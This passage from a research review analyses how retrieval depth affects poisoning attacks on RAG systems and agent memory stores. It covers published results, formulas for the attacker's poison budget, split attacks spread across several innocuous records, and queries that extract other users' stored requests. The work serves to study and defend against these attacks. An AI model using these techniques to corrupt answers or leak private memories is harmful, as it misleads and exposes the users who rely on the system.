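The attack succeeded only about half as often at k = 1, and raising k above 5 helped it little. The storage rate stayed about the same at every k, since k has no effect on what the agent saves. The difference came from retrieval, because the agent often missed the poisoned memories when it retrieved one record but usually picked up at least one when it retrieved five.

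The storage rates help explain why the gains stopped. An attack has little chance of succeeding if the saved memory has lost the attacker's aim, so the ceiling in the first setting was about 76%. The attack had already reached 73% at k = 5, so a longer list could add only about three percentage points. The gaps in the other settings were one, ten and three points, with the largest in the third setting, which also had the lowest retrieval rate. The levelling off is weak evidence that lists longer than five are harmless in general, because an attack whose records survived storage but ranked lower would have more to gain from them.

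Lengthening the lists from k = 5 to k = 9 could add at least some clean memories to most of them, and the store contained the correct answers, but Zang and colleagues report no drop in attack success.

They also held k at 5 and increased the number of clean memories from 100 to 3,000. Retrieval of the poison fell most in the third setting, from 99% with 100 memories to 86% with 1,000 and 77% with 3,000. The attack still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases in the largest store. The decline was much gentler than for MINJA and InjecMEM in Gowda's tests, presumably because Zang and colleagues' attacker had refined the poison against a practice store of 1,000 related memories.

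They also adapted Piehl and colleagues' targeted-question attack to this channel. The attacker now had to guess how the user would phrase the question, and the agent had to choose to save the material. In Mem0, the attack's retrieval rate at k = 5 was between 62% and 67%, depending on the agent framework. In the original experiment, where the attacker knew the questions and could chat with the system, it was 98.6% at k = 10. The difference in k complicates the comparison, but the figures suggest that the near-saturated lists in the original experiment depended partly on how much the attacker knew.

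### Reading private records out of the store

Retrieval depth also limits how much an attacker can steal from a memory store. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, studied queries that get an agent to reveal other users' past requests. The model receives only the k retrieved records, so one query can expose at most k of them. With 30 attack queries and a store of 200 records, the number of different requests extracted from a health-record agent rose from 8 at k = 1 to 59 at k = 5. For a shopping agent, it rose from 11 to 32. At k = 5, the 30 queries could have retrieved 150 different records, but many of the lists overlapped, so they retrieved only 65 for the health-record agent and 39 for the shopping agent. From k = 4, the shopping agent also reproduced the whole list less reliably, so some of the records it retrieved never reached the attacker.

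## When extra clean memories weaken the attack

The best evidence that a larger k can protect a system comes from document collections. The idea of diluting planted texts with clean ones goes back to *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 preprint that appeared at USENIX Security in 2025.

### Five false texts in a list of fifty

*PoisonedRAG* tested an attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets, planting five false texts per question. PaLM 2 answered the questions, and the attacker could not inspect the encoder. When the system retrieved five texts per question (k = 5), the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Success was high at every k up to five because nearly all the retrieved texts were false. It fell above five because the search had already returned almost all the planted texts, so the additional texts were nearly all clean.

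The researchers then tried a large k as a defence. At k = 50, the five planted texts made up about 10% of the list, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. For an attacker who knew the encoder's parameters, it fell from 94% to 43%. The larger k weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and the language model had to process ten times as many texts.

The attacker can respond by planting more memories. With five memories retrieved (k = 5), attack success rose with the number planted (N) until N reached five, then levelled off because the retrieved list had no more room. At k = 50, success kept rising as N grew beyond five.

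In another test, the researchers kept the list at five texts and varied how many were false. The table shows attack success when the attacker could not inspect the encoder.

| False texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack succeeded more often as the share of false texts rose, but not in proportion. One false text among four clean ones worked about half the time, and replacing the four clean texts with false ones only about doubled that rate. Replacing one of the five false texts with a clean one reduced success by only 6 to 12 percentage points.

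### When the next record helps the attacker

Consider a list that already holds j poisoned records and c clean ones. Write $g(j, c)$ for the chance that the reader follows the poison, and p for the chance that the next record in the ranking is poisoned. Raising k by one changes the attack's success by

$$\Delta = p\,[g(j+1, c) - g(j, c)] - (1-p)\,[g(j, c) - g(j, c+1)]$$

The first term is the attacker's gain if the next record is poisoned, and the second is the attacker's loss if it is clean. When the list contains no poison, the attacker has nothing to lose, so a longer list can only help. Once the search has returned every poisoned record, p is zero, and a longer list can only weaken the attack or leave it unchanged.

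Between these extremes, the answer depends on how the reader weighs the records. As an illustration, suppose that each poisoned record counts as much as w clean ones, and that the reader follows the poison with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

$$g(j, c) = \frac{wj}{wj + c}$$

With this formula, raising k by one helps the attacker when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{j}{c} \cdot \frac{wj + c + w}{wj + c + 1}$$

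The last fraction is close to 1 in a long list, so the condition is roughly $p > j/(j+c)$. Success then rises if the next record is more likely to be poisoned than one picked at random from the current list. The weight w has little effect on whether success rises or falls, but it has a large effect on the level of success.

The HotpotQA result at k = 50 gives a rough value for w. With five poisoned texts and 45 clean ones,

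$$\frac{5w}{5w + 45} = 0.41 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 6.3$$

so one poisoned text would count about as much as six clean ones. A rate of 41% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which would allow any weight from about four to nine.

### Three attacks that respond differently to k

The next table shows the formula's predictions for three kinds of attack, with w = 6. Each cell gives the number of poisoned records in the list, followed by the predicted attack success.

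| Poisoned records | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, ranked first to fifth | 5, success 100% | 5, success 86% | 5, success 40% |
| One twin for every clean record | about half, success about 86% | 5, success 86% | 25, success 86% |
| Four, ranked sixth to ninth | 0, success 0% | 4, success 80% | 4, success 34% |

The five top-ranked records behave like the texts in *PoisonedRAG*. As the list grows from 5 to 10 to 50 records, their share of it falls from 100% to 50% to 10%, and every record after the fifth weakens the attack.

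The twins are closer to the contradictions that Piehl and colleagues planted in Mem0. Half of the list is poisoned at every k, so the formula predicts no change. But the number of poisoned records grows from 5 to 25, and a reader that is more likely to accept a repeated claim might do worse with the longer list.

The four lower-ranked records have no effect at k = 5. The attack's success rate rises to 83% at k = 9, when the last of them enters the list, and then falls. A researcher who compared k = 5 with k = 10 would conclude that longer lists are dangerous, while one who compared k = 10 with k = 50 would conclude that they protect the system. Published depth tests may therefore disagree partly because they used different values of k.

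### Most extra records do not contain the answer

The formula treats all clean records alike, which is too simple. Applying it to the other HotpotQA results gives a different weight each time.

| Poisoned texts | Clean texts | Attack success | Implied weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 64% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 78% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 45 | 41% | 6.3 |

In the lists of five, the weight falls as the number of poisoned texts rises, perhaps because a second poisoned text mostly repeats the first. Repetition cannot explain the high weight in the list of fifty, which held all five poisoned texts. More likely, the clean texts far down the ranking had little to do with the question, so 45 of them corrected the reader less than 45 statements of the true answer would have.

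Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked how often retrieved texts support the correct answer. They ran 50 questions from Natural Questions through an unpoisoned system and had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five texts retrieved for each. Most questions had fewer than three relevant texts, and only a few had four.

They also tested what happens when the extra texts do contain the answer. For each question, they added five texts supporting the correct answer to the collection and raised k from 5 to 10. The attacker had planted one text per question, either from *PoisonedRAG* or from one of two versions of their own attack, CorruptRAG-AS and CorruptRAG-AK. The texts from their own attack also dispute the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini was the reader.

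| Dataset | Single PoisonedRAG text | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% | 97% → 74% |
| MS MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% | 96% → 77% |

Ten texts that included several correct ones weakened a plain false text far more than the fifty ordinary texts did in the earlier test. However, the attacker in that test had planted five texts instead of one, and the readers differed. This has limited use as a defence because the defender has to know the answer in advance. But it suggests that dilution depends mainly on how many of the added records contradict the poison.

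A memory store may have few such records. The 2025 version of Mem0 could leave its store unchanged when a new message repeated a known fact, so a user who mentioned an allergy in ten conversations might have only one record of it. Once the search has found that record, a larger k brings in memories about other things.

*EmoRAG* (2025) describes an attack in which a symbol in the query, such as an emoticon, moves the query's embedding towards the planted texts and away from the clean texts that would answer it. With five planted texts, raising k above five did not significantly reduce the attack's success on Natural Questions or MS MARCO. The longer lists contained more clean texts, but the altered query made relevant ones less likely to be among them.

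The reader's own knowledge also matters. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions that GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 could answer correctly without retrieval. The models abandoned their correct answers at an accelerating rate as the share of misleading texts increased. In *PoisonedRAG*, by contrast, the first false text did the most damage. If a reader still answers correctly when a few texts are misleading, but not when all of them are, replacing even one or two with clean texts could help a lot.

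Even when all the retrieved texts in that study were clean, however, GPT-4o departed from its original correct answer in 38% of cases and LLaMA 3.1 in 42%.

### One poisoned text against many clean ones

Zhang and colleagues found that both versions of CorruptRAG, which uses only one text per question, succeeded about as often at k = 30 as at k = 5 on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Dilution should weaken single-text attacks the most, because at k = 30 the attacker's text is at most 3% of the list. With w = 6, the formula predicts that success would fall from 60% at k = 5 to 17% at k = 30.

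For the formula to give 95% success at k = 30, one poisoned text would have to count as much as about 550 clean ones. More likely, the reader nearly always followed the poisoned text when the list contained it. In terms of the sign condition, an extra clean record would then barely weaken the attack. Adding correct answers in the earlier test did reduce CorruptRAG's success, so the reader responded to some clean texts, but not to the ordinary ones that a longer list brought in.

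*DisarmRAG* (2025) falls between these results. Here the attacker also compromises the retriever so that a planted instruction ranks at or near the top. The success rate generally fell as k grew, but with GPT-4o mini it stayed above 70% when k was twice the number of planted texts. Under the formula, each planted text would need at least 2.3 times the weight of a clean one to produce that result.

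*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tests the largest amount of clean text. Korn planted one poisoned passage for each of 921 Natural Questions items, all of which had at least one correct passage in the top ten. A standard system read ten retrieved passages. Another system had access to every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and wrote small programs to search and compare them. Both used GPT-5-mini and answered about 92% of the questions correctly without an attack.

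Korn used two kinds of poison. One was a plain false passage, with no special effort to make it rank high, and the other was a CorruptRAG-AK text. The table counts only questions that each system answered correctly without poison.

| | Ten passages | About 2,600 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain false passage, attack success | 30.7% | 16.1% |
| CorruptRAG-AK text, attack success | 81.9% | 24.4% |

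With the plain passage, exposure and dilution worked against each other. The ten retrieved passages included it for about 61.5% of all questions, and the larger collection included it for about 94.5%. Although exposure rose by half, the attack's success fell by almost half. When the ten-passage system retrieved the plain passage, the attack succeeded 49.3% of the time.

Dilution may not fully explain the lower success rate, and Korn says that his design cannot separate its effect from that of the different way of processing the passages. If a reader weighed all 2,600 passages against each other, a success rate of 24.4% would mean that the CorruptRAG-AK text outweighed more than 800 clean ones. The model presumably filtered out most of the passages before comparing any. A third system, an agent that could search repeatedly and got ten passages per search, also resisted the attack much better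 than the ordinary one, and CorruptRAG-AK succeeded against it on 43.8% of questions. So a better procedure for reading the evidence probably helps even without thousands of clean passages, and the 24.4% result does not show that an ordinary reader would be safer with a list of 2,600.

### More candidates for the same short list

Some systems search in two stages. The first stage fetches a pool of candidates, and then a model called a reranker selects the few that go to the language model. A larger pool gives the reranker more clean texts to choose from without adding to the number the language model receives.

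*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested this with five planted texts per question. The reader, Llama 3 8B, always received five texts. As the pool grew from 40 to 100 texts, attack success fell gradually and accuracy rose slightly. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time with a pool of 100.

The paper attributes the decline to dilution, but the reader never received more than five texts. The extra clean texts could help only by displacing poisoned ones, which rarely happened. In the HotpotQA test with a pool of 100, about 89% of the texts that reached the reader were still poisoned. In a one-stage search, by contrast, raising k can add clean records but cannot displace poisoned ones already in the list.

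### How many poisoned records the attacker needs

Dilution works only if the poison budget stays small relative to k. In the formula, an attack succeeds half the time when the poisoned and clean records have equal total weight, $wN = k - N$. The attacker therefore needs

$$N = \frac{k}{w + 1}$$

poisoned records in the list. With w = 6, this means two records at k = 10, eight at k = 50 and 29 at k = 200, the value Mem0 used for its published benchmark results. A defender who doubles k roughly doubles the attacker's work.

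Needing more poisoned records is a bigger obstacle for an attacker when each record is harder or riskier to add. An attacker who wants to poison a Wikipedia-based collection may have to edit more pages and risk more attention from other editors. In a memory store that saves facts from ordinary chat, an attacker with access may only have to send more messages, though the memory system could merge records that repeat each other.

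The budget per question can also be misleading, because a poisoned record may be retrieved for questions other than its target. This rarely happened in *PoisonedRAG*, where planted texts affected retrieval for at most 0.9% of 1,000 untargeted questions. The collection held millions of texts on unrelated subjects, so the system could retrieve few false texts for a targeted question beyond the five planted for it, and a larger k diluted those five with clean ones.

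*UniC-RAG* (2025) tests planted texts that each target many queries and share the same aim. When the researchers expanded the list of retrieved texts to 30, 40 and 50, the search found planted texts more often on all four datasets, because the longer list reached some that a shorter one would have missed. They concluded that the attack became more effective, despite a minor decline in their results, which they attribute to useful information in the extra clean texts.

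This may explain why *PoisonedRAG* and the Mem0 experiment show different effects from retrieving more. If each question in Piehl and colleagues' targeted-question attack had retrieved no poisoned memory but its own, the formula with w = 6 predicts that attack success would have fallen from 40% at k = 10 to 17% at k = 30, and the answers should have improved. Instead they got slightly worse, as they might if the longer lists also included poison written for other questions.

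### Dilution in a memory store

As k grew, the weaker attacks in the backdoor paper *MemPoison* (not the benchmark of the same name) got poison into more of the retrieved lists, but their success peaked near k = 5 and then declined. Beyond that point, the extra clean memories made the reader less likely to follow the poison, and this effect outweighed the benefit of the poison being retrieved more often. The low-ranked records in the worked example above follow the same pattern.

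Clean memories did not weaken the paper's own attack, which succeeded on every triggered query at every k tested. The attack used only five poisoned memories, so any list of more than five had to include clean ones. Each poisoned memory ties the attacker's claim to the trigger, a phrase that ordinary memories are unlikely to contain. The clean memories may therefore have contained nothing that contradicted the claim.

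Adding clean memories to the store did little to weaken the attack. The researchers planted one poisoned record and increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 7,000, but the poisoned record still ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries.

A decline in attack success can also hide other damage. In the main experiment, where the store kept records word for word, MINJA cut a personal assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to 46%. The paper's own attack, which keeps its records well away from the clean ones, reduced it only to 90%. As k rose above 5, MINJA's attack success fell, but accuracy on ordinary questions kept getting worse. A developer who measured only attack success might miss that the assistant was giving everyone else more wrong answers.

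## Attacks that need several memories retrieved together

In most of the attacks described so far, a single poisoned memory could be enough to change an answer. An attacker can also split a false conclusion across several records that each look harmless. The model reaches the conclusion only when all of them are retrieved together, so the attack fails at a small k and may start to work when a designer raises k.

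### A false conclusion in three pieces

Suppose that the attacker adds three records to the six about Dana's dinner, and none of them says that Dana eats meat.

| Planted record | Cosine similarity to the query | Rank among the nine records |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is on the same diet as Marcus | 0.94 | 2 |
| The Harbour diet is mostly red meat | 0.84 | 5 |
| Marcus follows the Harbour diet | 0.50 | 8 |

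The reader needs all three records to reach the false conclusion. At k = 5, it has the records that Dana shares a diet with Marcus and that the Harbour diet is mostly red meat, but not the one that connects them. That record mentions neither Dana nor a meal, so it ranks low and is retrieved only at k = 8. By then the list also includes the true record that Dana is a vegetarian, and the reader might detect the conflict, but at any smaller k it could not reach the false conclusion.

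The usual measures are misleading here. The retrieved list counts as a hit from k = 2, but the attack only becomes possible at k = 8. By then, the poisoned share of the list has fallen from one half to three eighths.

### Why success starts late and then climbs

Let an attack need m pieces, with ranks $r_1, \dots, r_m$. The chance that the list contains all of them is

$$J(k) = \Pr[\max(r_1, \dots, r_m) \le k]$$

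The hit rate depends on the best-ranked poisoned memory, while $J(k)$ depends on the worst-ranked piece. When k is below m, the list is too short to hold all m pieces, so $J(k) = 0$.

As an illustration, suppose that three pieces fall at random places in a ranking of 30 records. Then

$$J(k) = \frac{k(k-1)(k-2)}{30 \times 29 \times 28}$$

| k | At least one piece in the list | All three pieces in the list |
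|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 28% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 72% | 3% |
| 20 | 97% | 28% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Raising the number of retrieved memories, k, from 10 to 20 increases the hit rate by about a third but makes retrieving all three pieces more than nine times as likely. In a store of N records, the chance $J(k)$ of retrieving all m pieces is roughly $(k/N)^m$ when k is well above m, so doubling k multiplies it by about $2^m$.

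An attacker would normally write the pieces to resemble the expected question, so real curves should rise at a smaller k than this one. The same arithmetic applies to the true records needed to answer a multi-hop question. A designer who raises k until the search reliably finds all of those records also makes the search more likely to find all the pieces of a split attack.

The threshold at k = m assumes that the pieces stay in separate records and that only the search adds records to the prompt. A memory system that writes summaries could merge two pieces into one record. Some systems also follow links from the records they find. Yang and colleagues describe a case in Memora where the search returned 12 facts and the system then added seven linked episodes. The search did not return the poisoned episode, but one of the harmless facts had a link to it, so the agent received it anyway.

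### Split attacks in the MemPoison benchmark

The *MemPoison* benchmark of July 2026 directly tests how split attacks depend on k. It has 1,227 cases, each with some clean background records, one or more planted records, and a later task. *MemPoison* ran every case with and without the planted records on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The corruption rate is the share of poisoned runs where the answer matched the attacker's target. The table gives the average rates at k = 3 with no defence.

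| Level of attack | Cases | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: one record that is harmful by itself | 353 | 45.4% |
| Split: several records that are harmful together | 253 | 51.7% |
| Dormant: a record that becomes harmful when a later condition is met | 621 | 76.7% |

These rates may be somewhat too high. A program scored the answers by comparing words, and the researchers checked it against two human annotators on a sample of 800 answers. The program marked as poisoned all 193 answers that both annotators called poisoned, but also 63 that they called ambiguous.

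For the depth test, the researchers changed only k. Corruption from split attacks was lower at small k and rose most steeply from about k = 2. This fits the benchmark's analysis, which treats the pieces of a split attack as a pair, because a list needs at least two entries to hold a pair. Clean accuracy stayed about level from k = 1 upwards, so longer lists were probably not just confusing the models.

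The steep rise would probably come at a larger k in a real assistant. The benchmark's main tests rank records by the words they share with the query, not by embeddings, and each store holds only the records for one case. Even so, retrieving three records often missed a piece of the attack. In runs with filters on what the system stores, 38.6% of split attacks had every piece stored but not every piece retrieved.

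### What happened when the pieces were removed

The researchers also tested whether the pieces caused the corruption, which the depth test alone cannot show. They took runs in which the list contained every piece, removed the pieces, and asked the same question again with everything else unchanged. The corruption rate for split attacks fell from 86.2% to 1.8%.

Both figures cover only poisoned runs in which the system had stored and retrieved all the pieces, so 86.2% measures the effect of a complete set, not how often a split attack succeeds overall. These runs also seem to include some with defences. Direct attacks that met the same criterion had a corruption rate of 37.4%, below the 45.4% for all undefended runs, even though retrieving the harmful record should make corruption more likely.

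Removing the pieces also shortened the list, which might have helped by itself. In a second version, the researchers deleted the pieces from the store and repeated the search, so that other records could take their places. This corrected 90.5% of the answers that split attacks had corrupted, compared with 88.9% in the first version, so the shorter list was not the reason for the recovery.

Taking out all the pieces at once does not show that each one was necessary. The researchers also removed one piece at a time and measured how far the answer's match with the attacker's target fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the falls after removing each piece alone, and $\Delta_{12}$ for the fall after removing both. They report

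$$\Delta_{12} = 0.478, \qquad \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 - \Delta_{12} = 0.176$$

so removing a single piece lowered the match by 0.327 on average. If both pieces had been strictly necessary, removing either one would have had the full effect of 0.478. If each had contributed separately, the average would have been 0.239. The result lies between the two, so one piece often had some influence without the other, and some of these attacks might do a little harm even at k = 1. Part of that influence may come from the scoring, since an answer based on one piece can still repeat some of the attacker's words.

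### Split attacks in a larger store

If the search finds each piece independently, a larger store should weaken split attacks more than direct ones, because halving the chance of finding each piece quarters the chance of finding both. *MemPoison* tests Mem0 at k = 3 with 50, 200 and 500 background records. The table compares the corruption rates for the smallest and largest stores.

| Search method | Reader | Direct attacks, 50 → 500 records | Split attacks, 50 → 500 records |
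|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Qwen3 32B | 21.4% → 11.0% | 31.4% → 11.9% |
| Embeddings | GPT-5 | 20.8% → 11.8% | 38.0% → 8.1% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Qwen3 32B | 45.1% → 29.8% | 58.3% → 37.8% |
| Embeddings and keywords | GPT-5 | 52.9% → 33.2% | 63.6% → 40.7% |

With embeddings alone, corruption from direct attacks roughly halved, while corruption from split attacks fell by 62% with Qwen3 and 79% with GPT-5. Squaring the share of direct-attack corruption that remained would predict falls of 74% and 68%, which is fairly accurate on average but not for each model. With the combined search, both kinds of attack lost a little over a third of their effect. The pieces may have shared keywords with the question, so the search tended to find or miss them together. The results for the combined search are less reassuring but more relevant, because Mem0 now uses keywords as well as embeddings.

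This test kept k at 3. In the larger stores, a longer list would probably recover some of the missing pieces.

### Pieces that add up

Some attacks spread a claim over several texts without needing all of them to be retrieved. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five documents per question, each mostly harmless but leaning towards the same false answer. They tested 108 combinations of settings on questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with k = 2, 3 and 5. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased attack success by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The rise was gradual, as one would expect when each document adds some support and none is essential.

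Pereira and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success to weak signals adding up across the longer list. But the hit rate also rose by 14.1 points, so some questions received their first poisoned document. The models also declined to answer 5.6 points less often, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. Adding a clean second copy of the document collection lowered attack success by 8.4 points, slightly more than the longer list had raised it.

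A larger k stops helping a split attack once the search reliably finds every piece. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-piece attack on document collections at k = 10. Across three collections and three encoders, the search retrieved both pieces for 95% to 100% of questions, so nearly all documents beyond the first ten would be clean. Even without wording tuned to the model reading the documents, the attack misled Gemini 2.0 Flash on 40% to 66% of questions, although only two of the ten documents were poisoned. Having the model read each document separately and take a vote weakened the attack, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on honest multi-hop questions.

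The *InceptionRAG* paper also reports that larger models are more vulnerable, and attributes this to their better reasoning. The benchmark results give this explanation only limited support. Split attacks corrupted 59.7% of GPT-5's answers and 43.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's, a gap of 16.8 points before rounding. But the gap was almost as large, at 13.8 points, for direct attacks, which don't require the model to combine records.

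### Several kinds of poison beside each clean memory

Piehl and colleagues also tested combined attacks on Mem0, which place two or three different poisoned memories beside each clean one. Each poisoned memory can do harm alone, so these are not split attacks. The strongest combination, which paired general negations with instructions not to answer questions about a subject, cut Mem0's overall F1 from 23.60 to 2.87.

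The next table compares each of six pairs of attacks with the stronger attack in that pair used alone. "Refusal" means records that tell the reader not to answer, and "negation" means records that negate a particular fact. Where Piehl and colleagues give no overall score for a single attack, the figure is the average of its scores on the four question types, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

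| Pair of poisoned memories | F1, stronger part alone | F1, both together | Further fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and general negation | 5.79 | 2.87 | 50% |
| Refusal and harsh instruction | 6.47 | 3.61 | 44% |
| General negation and harsh instruction | 5.79 | 4.37 | 25% |
| General negation and contradiction | 5.79 | 5.16 | 11% |
| Negation and contradiction | 11.21 | 9.70 | 13% |
| Shuffled words and misspelled copies | 11.96 | 10.29 | 14% |

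Piehl and colleagues argue that different kinds of misleading record reinforce each other. But combining two kinds also doubles the number of poisoned memories. If Mem0 kept them all, the poisoned share of the store would rise from half to two thirds, and a list of ten retrieved memories would have room for about three clean ones instead of five. Part of the damage could therefore come from the loss of clean memories from the list. Separating the two effects would require a test with two poisoned memories of the same kind for each clean one.

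The closest available comparison is the targeted-question attack. With the same Llama reader, planting two false answers per question instead of one increased the loss in Mem0's average F1 from 44.1% to 53.0%. The second false answer thus reduced the remaining score by about 16%, close to the effect of the weaker pairs in the table. The two pairs that include refusals did much more damage with the same number of records, so the choice of records mattered as well as their number.

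Variety alone does not seem to explain the difference. Pairing an instruction or a denial with a false fact gives the most variety, but general negation and contradiction gained little from being combined. In the strongest pairs, both records discourage the reader from answering. Adding harsh instructions to the best pair as a third kind did not help either, since F1 was 2.95 instead of 2.87, a difference small enough to be chance.

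All the combined attacks used k = 10, so they provide no evidence about whether a larger k would make them stronger or weaker. Adding refusals to general negations lowered F1 by 2.92 points, while raising k from 10 to 30 under general negations alone lowered it by 0.59.

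## Similar but unhelpful memories lower accuracy without an attacker

A longer list can lower accuracy even when every record in it is genuine. In the dinner example, the lasagne record ranks second but doesn't help answer the question. Researchers use the term "hard negative" for a record that is very similar to the query but unhelpful. A larger k brings in more hard negatives, so some of the accuracy loss in a poisoned store might not come from false claims or instructions.

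### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, found this pattern in document collections. They gave four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, a growing number of retrieved passages for questions from Natural Questions. When the encoder e5 retrieved the passages, accuracy first rose and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, a keyword search, accuracy kept rising or fell only slightly. Yet e5's top 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

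To find out why, Jin and colleagues combined one passage that contained the answer with varying numbers of passages that did not. Accuracy generally fell as they added wrong passages. Those from e5, the stronger retriever, did more harm than those from BM25 or a random sample, seemingly because they were more convincing. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well, but not hard negatives, which are wrong passages that look relevant.

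A simple model shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Let $c(k)$ be the chance that the list contains the answer, and let d be the chance that any one of the other records misleads the reader. If these chances are independent,

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = c(k)\,(1-d)^{k-1}$$

Suppose d is 1% and $c(k)$ is 60% at k = 5, 75% at k = 10, 85% at k = 20 and 88% at k = 40. Accuracy then rises from 58% to 69% and 70%, before falling to 59%. The search finds fewer new answers as the list grows, but each extra record still adds a small risk. Mem0's clean scores followed a similar pattern, peaking at k = 20.

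### Measuring how distracting a passage is

The model treats every wrong record as equally misleading. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much passages differ. They gave a reader a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the reader answers anyway:

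$$DE_q(p) = 1 - \Pr(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

They then paired the correct passage with a distracting one and tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. A passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, while one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Highly distracting passages lowered accuracy the least for Llama 3.3 70B, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

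These losses may be somewhat larger than ordinary retrieval would cause, because Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write distracting passages. Some of these passages mention a wrong answer as a common misconception or an uncertain belief.

The highest-ranked irrelevant passages were the most distracting on average. With a reranker, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more distracting. An extra record at rank 30 should therefore do less harm than one at rank 3, so accuracy may fall more slowly at high k than the simple model predicts.

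### Separating similarity from length

A longer list contains both more text and more hard negatives, and either could lower the reading model's accuracy. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase from a passage, and cut the passages into 50-word snippets. They tested two small models as readers, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

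In one condition, the reader received the snippet with the answer plus the 19 highest-ranked wrong snippets from a BM25 search. In another, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with snippets from much further down the ranking. The two lists had the same number of snippets and almost the same length, and none of the wrong snippets contained the answer. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the reference answer exactly.

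| What the reader received | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct snippet alone | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Correct snippet and 19 hard negatives | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Correct snippet, 4 hard negatives and 15 lower-ranked snippets | 30.5% | 26.5% |

The 19 hard negatives lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 28 points, and replacing 15 of them recovered six points. Since length hardly changed, those six points are probably due to similarity, although the 95% interval runs from 1 to 11 points. Qwen's recovery of 4.5 points could be chance, but its F1 also showed a statistically significant rise, from 0.387 to 0.455.

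That leaves 22 of Phi-2's 28 points unexplained. Length could account for some of them. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened the input with masked tokens, which the model could not use. Across four tasks, 3,750 masked tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by 1.7 to 11.3 points. Phi-2's list of 20 snippets had only about 1,500 tokens, so length alone might explain a few points, or more if Phi-2 becomes less accurate near its limit of about 2,000 tokens.

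A second test by Repantis and colleagues also suggests that length was not the main cause. With 80-word snippets, Qwen scored 31.0% with the correct snippet alone and 29.5% with 19 hard negatives. The score with hard negatives was 7.5 points higher than in the 50-word test, even though the list was longer. Replacing 15 of the hard negatives did not change this score. Repantis and colleagues suggest that a longer snippet keeps more of the context that supports the answer, which makes the correct one easier to recognize. Memory records usually have fewer than 50 words, so the 50-word test is probably the better guide to them.

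The four hard negatives left in the list could explain much of the rest. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the input at a fixed length and varied the share of hard negatives in it. Accuracy usually fell most steeply as that share rose from zero to 10%. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, 58% of the total loss occurred in that range. The models tested included one with 80 billion parameters.

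Gao and colleagues explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input. If a share p of the distracting text consists of hard negatives, the correct passage receives this share of the attention:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}$$

Here, relative to the correct passage, a is the weight the distracting text would have if it were all easy to ignore, b is the weight it would have if it were all hard negatives, and c is the weight of everything else. In Llama 3.1 8B, b was about 340 times a when the easy text was a repeated filler sentence.

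With that ratio, 19 hard negatives would weigh as much as 6,460 filler snippets. Replacing 15 of them with filler would reduce the total to the weight of 1,375 filler snippets, and replacing the last four would reduce it to 19. The first replacement would remove 79% of the competing weight, and the second would remove 99% of the rest. Repantis and colleagues used real passages as replacements, which probably compete more than filler does, so the contrast in their test would be smaller. We can't tell how much the last four hard negatives lowered accuracy without a test that uses 19 lower-ranked snippets and no hard negatives.

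Accuracy may also have fallen because the model had to choose between snippets in a long list, and because the correct snippet was at a random position. The exact-match score overstates the damage, since many outputs marked wrong contained the right answer along with other words. With 19 hard negatives in the list, 70% of Phi-2's outputs still contained the right answer.

### Larger readers lose less

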